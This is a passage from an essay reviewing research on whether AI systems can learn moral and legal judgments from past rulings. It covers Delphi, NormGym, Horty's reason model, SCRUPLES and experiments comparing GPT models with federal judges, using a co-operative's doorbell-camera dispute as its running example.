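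Detailed training examples helped with such combinations. Training on a mix of bare actions, such as "speaking", and fuller ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy. Training on a set of bare actions seven times larger gave 87.1%. The clerk may therefore do more good by recording the circumstances of each dispute than by adding many one-line entries.

Delphi did much worse when visitors to its website asked stranger questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it said that spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children was wasteful but that spending $15 million was okay. Jiang and colleagues report that it also misjudged queries like "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which hardly anyone would get wrong. Presumably few crowdworkers had ever considered a case like that.

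Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's judgments. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, but only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. It also failed to adapt to the norms of some unfamiliar communities. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where the act is considered offensive, apparently because it defaulted to American norms.

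Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, crowdworkers checked and corrected Delphi's answers to 78,131 of the public's queries, and the researchers added the results to the training data. The share of rights statements that Delphi rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This fix helps only with cases that somebody has already thought to ask about. The second fix combined Delphi with ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill". The combined system breaks a situation into parts, collects judgments on the parts from Delphi and from the principles, and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative questions from the website, where the record had little to offer, and 2% worse on ordinary items from the bank.

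### The critics' case

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that no improvement in accuracy would make a system like Delphi safe. (Their critique first appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).) Their objection most relevant to unfamiliar cases is that learning from the Norm Bank, the training data, works only if its situations are representative of all those that call for moral judgment, and nobody knows how to tell whether they are. They add that even a model that learned the bank perfectly would only reproduce what one population would have said at one time.

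Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average judgment as the correct one. When visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close, which could be confirmed by weighing the ox. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and the majority view can include prejudice, as it does against Roma people in parts of Europe. Finally, Talat and colleagues argue that when a system outputs "it's wrong", this works as an instruction, whatever the designers intended, and that nobody can debate with the system.

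In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a predictor of what American participants would say, and they say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would. They also agree that principles should correct the crowd's prejudices, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They present their two repairs as first steps.

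This is a fair answer to the charge about averages, provided that people use Delphi only for prediction. It doesn't answer the worry about representative situations, and the article acknowledges that trade-offs between costs and benefits are under-represented in the bank. But that worry applies to people too. Nobody's upbringing is a representative sample of moral situations, yet people form sensible opinions about doorbell cameras. The worry is a good reason not to rely on a high score, but it doesn't show that generalising from a limited record is impossible.

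There is some evidence that Delphi did learn something more general. ETHICS (2021) is a collection of test questions on justice, duties, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The Norm Bank includes only the short scenarios from the commonsense part. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 training examples from each part of ETHICS and compared it with two models that had never learned from the bank. Delphi's accuracy was 2.5% to 100.9% higher in relative terms, so learning from the bank's everyday judgments helped with kinds of question that the bank did not contain.

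The comparison is encouraging, but relative gains can sound larger than they are, since going from 20% to 40% is also a 100% improvement. The co-operative has no rulings on cameras, let alone 100. ETHICS also has a harder test set, but harder questions aren't necessarily less familiar. A tester can make a test harder by picking questions that models get wrong, without adding any new topic. As Talat and colleagues note, the scenarios in ETHICS are meant to be clear-cut, so they reveal little about value conflicts.

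Exceptions are especially hard to learn from a record, because most rulings under a rule are ordinary applications of it. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes Delphi's difficulty with potentially unlawful acts. An emergency might justify running a red light, but being in a hurry never does. MoralExceptQA (2022) is a set of questions about when someone should break a rule. If a model answers such questions well without seeing any past exceptions, it shows general competence, not an ability to find exceptions in a record of ordinary cases.

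### Norms that no model has met before

Current models learned most everyday norms during their initial training, which makes it hard to tell whether they can learn a norm from cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing arbitrary norms.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language models in simulated cafés, shops and post offices where everyone is subject to a hidden norm, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. The study uses 50 norms and seven models. The model controls a newcomer, which has 200 steps to work out the norm while running errands. Anyone who breaks the norm, including the newcomer, gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer then starts new errands with only its written conclusion about the norm, and succeeds if it finishes them without breaking the norm.

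Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. None of the four smaller open models reached 4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded 90.7% of the time, so the main difficulty was discovering the norm. Carrying a norm over to a new setting was easier, and Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time in a building with an unfamiliar layout. The best human participants averaged 88%, a generous comparison because it counts only the best performance on each norm.

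In NormGym, the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all after watching others comply. This is a concern for learning from past decisions, because a record consists entirely of what happened to other people. But the experiment made such evidence unusually hard to use. The model's input contained only the previous ten steps and a running list of violations, so most of the compliant behaviour was no longer there. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken belief even though 173 moves by others contradicted it. A system with all 200 rulings in its input might do better. Learning from observation and punishment, as NormGym tests it, is closer to learning from a record than a quiz on familiar manners is, but the models never see a decided dispute with its facts and reasons.

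Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same broad families. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, or about 7 of 51 test runs, so practice at inferring some norms helped only a little with the others.

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) instead gives models the norms and tests whether they can apply them. Each case has invented rules, facts and priorities, and a program calculates the right answer from them. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone carrying out an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice carrying out an emergency rescue, so she may enter. She could not enter if there were no emergency, and if neither rule had priority, there would be no way to settle the conflict between them.

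Small models that Zhang fine-tuned on answers alone got every answer right but never fully and correctly explained why a wrong answer was wrong. When the training data also contained proofs and refutations, the models gave such explanations 95% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on the committee's rulings without the reasons for them may match the committee and still be unable to recognise a bad argument for the opposite ruling.

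Zhang's results also show how much the choice of test matters. In another task, the model compared two versions of a case and chose which of four kinds of change had been made. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Zhang's training method raised accuracy from 24% to 34% on new cases built on familiar patterns. On cases with unfamiliar patterns, such as chains of priorities, Zhang's method and the standard one both scored 26%, compared with 25% for guessing. Testing only familiar patterns would have missed this failure. The model was very small, and the comparison rests on one run. Because the rules are always in the input, *NormWorlds-CF* tests general competence at applying norms rather than learning from past decisions.

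### The same dispute told differently

A dispute with familiar facts can still reach the system in an unfamiliar form. The clerk writes "the resident installed a camera", whereas the resident writes "I only wanted to stop the thefts". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that such differences can have a large effect on models' judgments. They had one model rewrite 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had four others judge who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all kept the original conflict.

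| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short attempt at persuasion, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The order: explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| The position of the instructions in the input | 22.5% |
| The answer format: free advice instead of a fixed set of verdicts | 55.0% |

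The last figure is less reliable than the others because another model had to translate the free-form advice into verdicts, and two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of these translations. The other changes are harder to justify. Switching between "I" and "the main person" adds no facts, but it changed the verdict about three times as often as repeating the same question did.

The four models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, all of which are now old. Four others that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions or answer format changed. None of the models saw any past cases, so the study tests general competence. A few relevant precedents might make the verdicts more consistent, or their style might add more variation. The co-operative could reduce the problem by having the clerk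 rewrite each new dispute in the style of the record, but the parties would then depend heavily on the clerk's wording.

### Learning by analogy

Statistical learning fits a model to many cases at once, so a lone ruling like the one on the guard dog has little influence, but reasoning by analogy can start from a single precedent. In a method called structure mapping, a program matches two cases by the relationships in them and largely ignores what the things are. In the guard dog case, a resident keeps a dog for protection because she fears burglars, and the dog affects her neighbours. The camera case has the same structure, with thieves in place of burglars and the camera in place of the dog. The program then carries over whatever the new case lacks, which here is the committee's permission.

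*Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (Blass and Forbus, 2023) applied this idea to 100 Illinois lawsuits about assault, battery and trespass. The paper's program merges similar cases and keeps the facts that most of them share, on the theory that irrelevant details will differ from case to case. The result is a *schema*, an abstract pattern of facts that leads to liability. The program can compare a new case with past cases and schemas, or with schemas alone, or it can turn each schema into a logical rule. An answer counted as correct only if it stated who did what to whom and whether someone was liable.

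| Method | All 100 cases | 71 cases with liability | 29 cases without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules made from schemas | 47% | 33% | 83% |
| Analogy to schemas | 28% | 3% | 90% |
| Analogy to past cases and schemas | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| GPT-J, an early general language model | 12% | 16% | 3% |

The rules scored highest, but mainly on cases where nobody was liable. The program gives that answer whenever it fails to derive liability, so a program with no rules would get those 29 cases right. The methods improved considerably when allowed up to six attempts with a check after each. GPT-J reached 52%, and analogy to past cases and schemas reached 46%. Blass and Forbus conclude that their programs often find a suitable comparison but don't try it first. Modern language models would probably do far better than either language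 model tested here.

One result supports keeping unusual cases in a record. Direct analogy solved 17 cases, 11 of them by comparison with a single past case that the program had not merged with any other. A statistical method might have treated those past cases as noise.

The experiment did not include a new kind of dispute. The program always knew whether a lawsuit concerned assault, battery or trespass, and direct analogy used only past cases of the same type. Finding an analogy also doesn't settle whether to follow it. The guard dog and the camera share a structure, but the camera records while the dog only barks, which may be a reason to distinguish them. Earlier legal programs in the HYPO family handled this by retrieving the most similar precedent, generating an objection based on its differences from the new case, and then generating a reply. But people had to list in advance which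 facts could matter, and a list made before doorbell cameras existed might leave out filming. Language models can suggest new differences without such a list, but they seem to follow a precedent less closely when it comes from a different kind of request.

### Passing a case to the committee

If a system can detect that a dispute is unfamiliar, it can *abstain*, giving no ruling and passing the case to people. Suppose 80 of the next 100 disputes are familiar and the system gets 90% of them right, but it gets only half of the other 20 right. It will make 18 mistakes. Now suppose a detector flags 14 of the 20 unfamiliar disputes and wrongly flags 8 of the familiar ones. People decide those 22 disputes, and the system makes about 10 mistakes in the other 78.

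A detector could measure how similar the new dispute is to the closest past case, and flag it if no past case is similar enough. The search program in a retrieval system already calculates this, but it may match the camera dispute with old disputes about noisy doorbells. It might be better to have the system list the facts its draft ruling depends on, then look for a past ruling in which each fact mattered. No past ruling depended on filming, so the camera dispute would go to the committee. This check relies on the system listing the right facts, and a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it.

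Another method is to ask the same question many times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 dilemmas 15 times and measured how much its verdicts varied, using

variation = −(1/ln 5) × Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers that gave a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. A split of ten answers to five gives 0.40.

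Verdicts changed more often under rewording in cases where the model's repeated answers varied more. At a variation of about 0.05, the estimated chance of a change was between 15 and 25%, depending on the model. At 0.40 it was between 35 and 55%. The correlation was moderate, from 0.23 to 0.49, when the researchers used separate answers to measure variation and to set the original verdict. Repeated questioning therefore identifies many unstable verdicts. But the researchers did not pass those cases to people, so the study cannot show that doing so would improve the final decisions.

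Repeated questioning is good at finding borderline cases, including familiar ones such as the terrier that the committee allowed in March and refused in June, but it may miss an unfamiliar case that the system decides the same way every time. If fine-tuning has taught the system to always side with a frightened resident, it could allow the camera all 15 times it is asked.

The question's format also affects whether a model abstains. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models gave no verdict on 21% of the unaltered dilemmas when they could answer freely. When they had to choose from a fixed set of options that included "no verdict", they abstained at most 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on the committee's rulings would probably make abstaining even rarer, because none of the 200 labels is "pass this to the committee".

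The committee would also need to find out what its detector misses. If it hears only the flagged disputes, it never learns how it would have decided the others. It could learn this by deciding a random share of all disputes without seeing a draft, which would also help it keep track of its changing norms.

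## Whether past trade-offs settle new conflicts between values

The committee would not have to hear the camera dispute if its old rulings had already settled it. The argument's fifth premise allows for that possibility. Each ruling shows how the committee weighed one value against another, and a system could apply the same weighing to other conflicts. In the guard-dog ruling, the committee put one woman's safety above her neighbours' quiet, and an advocate has to explain how that bears on a conflict between safety and privacy.

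### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* is one of the most exact accounts of how a precedent constrains later deciders. It treats the facts that matter in a case as *factors*, each of which favours one side. The decider picks a winner and cites one or more of the winner's factors as the reason. The ruling gives that reason priority over all the factors that favoured the losing side in that case. Later deciders may rule as they like, so long as they never reverse a priority set by an earlier ruling.

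Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2026), in *Rule-based Classifier Models*, express this as a test that a program can run. A precedent settles a new case if

*R* ⊆ *F* and *G* ⊆ *L*

where *R* is the reason cited in the precedent, *L* is the set of factors on its losing side, and *F* and *G* are the new case's factors for and against the side that won before. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". So the reason that won last time has to be present again, and the other side can have nothing that it lacked last time.

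Suppose a claimant won because of factor p1, although d1 favoured the defendant.

| Claimant's factors in the new case | Defendant's factors in the new case | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | d1 | The claimant wins |
| p1 and p3 | d1 | The claimant wins, since p3 only strengthens the claim |
| p3 | d1 | Nothing, since p1 is missing |
| p1 | d1 and d2 | Nothing, since nobody has weighed p1 against d2 |

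In the last case the decider can choose either side, but to rule for the defendant the decider has to cite d2, which distinguishes this case from the earlier one. Ruling for the defendant because of d1 alone would mean that d1 outweighs p1, which would reverse the precedent.

How many new cases a precedent settles depends on the reason given for it. If the committee allowed the guard dog because of the burglary alone, it must also allow a burgled couple to keep a barking dog. If it cited both the burglary and the fact that the woman lived alone, it can decide the couple's case either way. Suppose five of the clerk's ten features favour the resident, five favour the neighbours, and barking was the only one against the dog. Then the first reason settles 32 of the 1,024 possible cases, and the second settles 16. A single ruling can settle this many only because the model assumes that each feature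 always favours the same side.

The camera dispute also involves filming, which favours the neighbours and appears in none of the 200 rulings. No ruling that allowed something can settle the dispute, because none of them decided that other reasons outweighed filming. The reason model therefore gives no answer, however many guard-dog rulings there are. This is still useful, because a program running the test could pass the case to the committee.

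A precedent still holds when a new value supports the side that would have won without it. Suppose the committee once refused a burglar siren because it woke people, even though its owner feared burglars. It must then also refuse a siren that both wakes people and films them. But the reason to allow the doorbell camera is familiar and the reason to refuse it is new, so this test can't settle the case, however many old rulings there are.

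### From factors to values

An advocate who wants precedents to apply to more cases can ask why each factor mattered. Berman and Hafner (1993), in *Representing Teleological Structure in Case-Based Legal Reasoning*, argued that the programs of their day compared cases factor by factor and left out the purposes behind the law. Their examples were old disputes about wild animals, the best known of which is *Pierson v. Post*. Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off.

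| Case | In the claimant's favour | In the defendant's favour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707): a neighbour fires guns to scare ducks from a decoy pond | He caught ducks for a living; he was on his own land | He had not yet caught these ducks | Claimant |
| *Pierson v. Post* (1805): a rival takes a hunted fox | He was in pursuit | He had not yet caught the fox | Defendant |
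| *Young v. Hichens* (1844): a rival takes fish from a nearly closed net | He fished for a living | He had not yet caught the fish; his rival fished for a living too | Defendant |

These factors are very specific, but each serves a broader value. Requiring a hunter to catch an animal before he owns it prevents quarrels over who saw it first. Protecting the duck catcher's trade encourages useful work, and protecting him on his own land keeps property secure. Later researchers, notably Trevor Bench-Capon, attached a value to each factor and inferred a ranking of values from the outcomes. Such a ranking applies to cases as physically different as those about a duck pond and a fishing net.

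The ranking is still uncertain. *Keeble* shows that useful work and secure property together outweigh the value of clear ownership, but not whether useful work would do so alone. *Young* doesn't settle this, because the fisherman who lost and his rival were both working, so useful work supported both sides. All three cases fit either ranking, whether useful work alone is placed above clear ownership or below it. The two rankings would give different results for a fisherman in open water whose catch a holidaymaker scares away for fun, but none of the three courts had to decide such a case.

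The result for the co-operative depends on which value the neighbours' complaint falls under. If filming, like barking, threatens the peaceful enjoyment of a home, the committee should allow the camera, because the guard-dog ruling ranks safety above that value. If filming threatens privacy, the ruling doesn't cover it.

Di Florio and colleagues show where this choice enters. They build on a later version of the reason model, in which plain facts support intermediate conclusions, and these support the outcome. In a new case only the plain facts are known, so whether a precedent applies often depends on a further condition. Here, the guard-dog ruling settles the dispute if filming intrudes on a home in the sense that barking does, and if this is the only way in which filming counts against the camera. But no ruling links filming to intrusion, so the committee has to make that link itself,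 which is most of the decision.

A ranking of values also lets the committee combine precedents, which the two-part test does not do because it compares a new case with one precedent at a time. Suppose the committee once overrode a tenant's objection and sent a plumber into his flat to silence a banging pipe. In that ruling it put quiet above privacy, and in the guard-dog ruling it put safety above quiet. Together, the rulings imply that safety comes before privacy, so the committee should allow the camera, although it has never weighed those two values against each other.

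This is the best case for the premise, and it may well work when the amounts at stake are similar. But the plumber was in the flat for half an hour, while the camera films the family's door every day. A committee that gives up a little privacy for a lot of quiet, and a little quiet for a lot of safety, is not committed to giving up a lot of privacy for a little safety. Avoiding this mistake would require a record of rulings involving different amounts of each value, such as the committee's refusal of a plumber's visit because it would have lasted a week.

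### Precedents that conflict

So far the record has been consistent. But suppose the committee allowed the March terrier because its owner was lonely, and refused an indistinguishable one in June because it barked. The first ruling ranks company above quiet, and the second reverses that ranking. Taken literally, a duty to keep the record consistent now forbids every further ruling, even about parties, because no addition can make the record consistent again. A sensible fix is to require only that a new ruling add no new contradictions.

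That repair still doesn't settle the next lonely terrier owner's case. Di Florio and colleagues want to combine their work with earlier work that resolves conflicts between decisions using the date of each decision and the rank of the court. In a legal system, a higher court's ruling might take precedence over a lower court's, or a later ruling over an earlier one. The co-operative has only one committee, so it can use only the dates. Preferring the June ruling is reasonable if the committee meant to overrule the March one, but not if its members were just in a worse mood.

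### Considerations that change sides

The reason model assumes that each factor always favours the same side, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral considerations behave like this. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it gives me no reason if I learn that you stole the book from a library. Dancy concludes that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. He therefore holds that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, a view called *particularism*.

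Similarly, a resident of the co-operative who is often away has a stronger claim to a doorbell camera, because nobody is home to watch for parcels, but a weaker claim to a guard dog, which would bark all day with nobody to quiet it. Fear doesn't always support a resident's request either. If a household wants the camera only because it distrusts a new family's nationality, most people would say that its fear gives the committee no reason to allow the camera. A program that learned from the guard-dog ruling that fear supports the resident would wrongly count that fear in the household's favour.

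Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, have two main replies. One is that the examples leave out part of the reason. The full reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from someone entitled to it, and this always counts in favour of returning it. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) offers a related solution, in which a principle holds by default but other facts can exclude it. If the lender stole the book, the theft excludes the default that borrowed things should be returned.

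In the other reply, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (*Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, 2000) point out that people learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Nobody could do this if right actions had no pattern in common, and any such pattern is in effect a principle, even if nobody can put it into words.

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn from cases without principles. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested the idea by training a small network to classify cases of killing and of allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, based on short descriptions that included motives and consequences. The network learned to classify some new cases without anyone giving it a principle, which partly supports Dancy. Generalists can answer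 that the pattern the network learned in training is the principle.

Guarini thought that revising old judgments was harder to explain without principles. Someone who notices that two of their verdicts conflict has to decide which one to give up, and he argued that principles best explain how people do this. The committee has to make this decision about its two terrier verdicts. A system that has only learned to classify disputes may predict the next verdict on a terrier quite well and still have no basis for choosing between the two old ones.

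The generalists seem right that there must be some pattern, or else learning from the record would be hopeless. But the pattern may be a principle with dozens of unstated exceptions, and the co-operative's 200 rulings may show very few of them. The particularists' warning therefore applies in practice even if their theory is wrong. The weight a consideration had in one kind of dispute is uncertain evidence of its weight in another.

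### How context moves language models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much the context of a dilemma changes a language model's verdict. They used 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a common moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save the gang's hostages. They altered each description in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced the strangers with the decider's family or friends. The available actions and their main results stayed the same.

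The researchers asked 22 language models about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models usually kept to the rule. Added context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. Models that kept to the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

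People's judgments also shifted, but for somewhat different reasons. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with people close to the person deciding raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by 10.5 points, and stated benefits raised it by 8.3.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to context as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the survey on half of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.09 when the change concerned family and friends. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts correlated with people's at 0.61 when the change was emotional. Correlations from 20 dilemmas are very imprecise, so the ranking of particular models may not be reliable. Even so,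 a high agreement score on ordinary noise disputes would not show the co-operative that a system adjusts its trade-offs as the committee would when the person complaining is a frightened child.

These shifts don't prove Dancy right, because a generalist can treat "the hostages are your family" as one more factor with a fixed weight. The direction of the shifts is also unsurprising, since Sauter and Schirmer chose changes that psychologists already expected to push people towards breaking rules. They did not test morally irrelevant additions, so any extra sentence might have had some effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results make this less likely. In their experiment, a trivial detail changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did, though they used a different set of models and dilemmas.

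Whether such sensitivity is good depends on the job. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need less of it and a personal assistant more. They adjusted it in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by recording how the model's internal numbers differed between the plain and altered versions of the dilemmas, then adding or subtracting that difference while the model was answering. This lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points. Someone still has to choose how sensitive the model should be, and past rulings on disputes between strangers give little guidance on how much a family tie should count.

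### Conflicts that divide people

A past trade-off is weaker evidence if the people who made it were closely divided. Most records don't show this because they contain only the outcome. A committee that voted three to two to allow a camera would write "allowed", just as a unanimous committee would, and in Horty's model the two rulings set the same priority.

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,766 real-life stories from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, along with 626,714 verdicts from other users on who was in the wrong. In one sample, about 54% of the verdicts blamed the other person, 30% blamed the story's author, 9% blamed nobody, 5% blamed everybody, and the remaining 2% asked for more information. Each story is also labelled with the verdict that got the most votes.

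Half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer, so this label can depend on which users happened to vote. If 60% of the forum would blame the author and 40% would blame the other person, and eight users chosen at random vote, there is about a 17% chance that most of them blame the other person and a 23% chance of a tie. A system that learns only from the label treats such a story as having one right answer, and a tester who uses the label counts the opposite verdict as a mistake.

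Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor, one that knew exactly what share of the community would give each verdict, would have an F1 score of only 70.7 out of 100 on the labels. Human participants scored 49.0, and RoBERTa, the better of the two language models tested, scored about 30. Better models would therefore still fall well short of 100, because community members disagree about the verdicts.

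Results from a second test are more encouraging for simple conflicts. Crowdworkers compared pairs of short actions, such as telling a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and picked the less ethical one. A version of RoBERTa scored 78.3 against an estimated ceiling of 84.6, so even an old model could rank isolated acts nearly as well as possible. It did poorly on stories in which several people had acted and each had an excuse, as in most disputes between neighbours.

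Training on the full spread of votes instead of the winning verdict helped only a little. It cut RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the stories from 1.043 to 1.027, about 5% of the way to the estimated best of 0.735. One method that counted every vote as a separate example did not improve RoBERTa, probably because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training.

The full votes also make it possible to distinguish uncertainty about what residents think from an even split among them. An ordinary model could give the camera a 50% chance of approval in either case. Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of the model so that it predicts a range of possible vote shares. A wide range means that the prediction is uncertain, and a narrow one around 50% means that people disagree. The committee should look for further precedents if the range is wide, but more precedents won't help if residents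 are evenly divided, because there is no shared trade-off to find.

### Precedent against sympathy

Even a precedent that clearly covers a case may seem to lead to an unjust result. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how GPT-4o responds when precedent conflicts with sympathy for a party. They gave it the simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in Spamann and Klöhn's research. The appeal has four versions, which vary whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Comparing GPT-4o's decisions across the versions separates the effect of the precedent from that of the defendant.

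Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o was much closer to the law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* than to the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. Among other things, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but it always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote for the researchers, who lightly edited it, concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. But the experiment shows only that several prompts failed with one model. Fine-tuning on judges' actual decisions might have changed the result.

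A follow-up by the same researchers, *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges, in which the question was which state's law applied. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the experiment varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived in this case.

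Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decider reached the legally correct answer:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

On one reading, the leading models follow the law more closely than the judges do. GPT-5 applies the law that the state has adopted, regardless of who the opposing party is. Many people want this from a judge, and the judges' 52% is close to chance. Not all language models follow the law strictly, however, since two of those in the table did no better than the judges.

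Posner and Saran prefer a different reading. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, so the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength". GPT-4o decided much as students do, they reason, so it must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote this argument in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, by asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

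The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because professionals may be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* describes the effect of sympathy on the judges as bias. The details that made the defendant sympathetic had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a judge who is more lenient towards a likeable war criminal is not obviously correcting an injustice.

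The car-accident results give the second reading even less support. If the judges departed from the law out of a sense of justice, their decisions should have favoured the sympathetic party, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of this. If they were using the discretion a loose standard gives them, they should have followed South Dakota's standard less often than Wyoming's rule, and the evidence for that was weak at best. With only 61 judges, the experiment could have missed modest effects of either kind. Many of the judges may also have just found a technical question confusing.

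Neither experiment includes a precedent that nearly everyone would think it wrong to follow, so neither shows whether the models would follow one. A fairer test of judgment would use a case like that of the unpopular tenant whose comings and goings a doorbell camera would expose. The committee's ruling on an earlier camera might cover the facts exactly, and the tester could see whether the system notices that this tenant has more to lose. Horty's model would permit a different ruling if the tenant's unpopularity counts as a new factor, and would require the same ruling otherwise. Someone therefore has to decide which facts can count as factors before anyone can call the system lawful or unwise.

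The record may not help with that decision. Posner argues that language models learn the law's "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, but not what moved the judges. In the war-crimes experiment, Spamann and Klöhn found such a gap between the judges' decisions and their written reasons. If the committee sometimes showed mercy but always gave a rule as its reason, its record contains the trade-off it was willing to defend rather than the one it made. Whether a system should follow the written trade-off depends on whether the unwritten reason was compassion or favouritism.

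Judges can also object to a binding precedent while following it. Norton told Rapoport that she would "hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote about her objection, and that she might urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns the lawyers beforehand that the result may hurt them and suggests that they settle. The co-operative's system could similarly draft the ruling that precedent requires and attach a note when the result looks unfair. The committee, which can overrule its own precedents, would then decide. But the system would first have to recognise the unfairness, and GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts even when Posner and Saran told it to consider them.

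## Experiments that compare decisions with and without past cases

A record of past decisions might improve a system's decisions overall even if each premise fails in some disputes. The most direct test is to have the same system decide the same cases with and without that record.

### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang ran such a test on their procedure, *case law grounding*, which has three steps. A search program first *retrieves* the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then *selects* the precedents, marking each retrieved case as either supporting the same outcome in the new case or not applying because it differs in an important way. The last step *decides* by choosing the most common outcome among the selected precedents or, if two outcomes tie, the one with the closest precedent.

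Suppose the search returns 15 of the co-operative's rulings for a new dispute about a barking dog, and the model selects the five that matter. If the committee allowed the dog in three of those rulings and refused it in two, the procedure allows this dog. Chen and Zhang call the selected precedents *binding* because their outcomes determine the decision, without a separate verdict from the model.

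The procedure can't pass a case to people. If the model selects none of the 15 rulings, the outcome of the closest one applies anyway. The model might correctly reject every ruling retrieved for the doorbell camera, and the decision would still copy the outcome of the closest one, a dispute over a noisy doorbell. The model can also influence the count, because the prompt gives each past outcome before the question of whether the case is relevant. A model already biased towards the camera's owner could select the rulings in the owner's favour.

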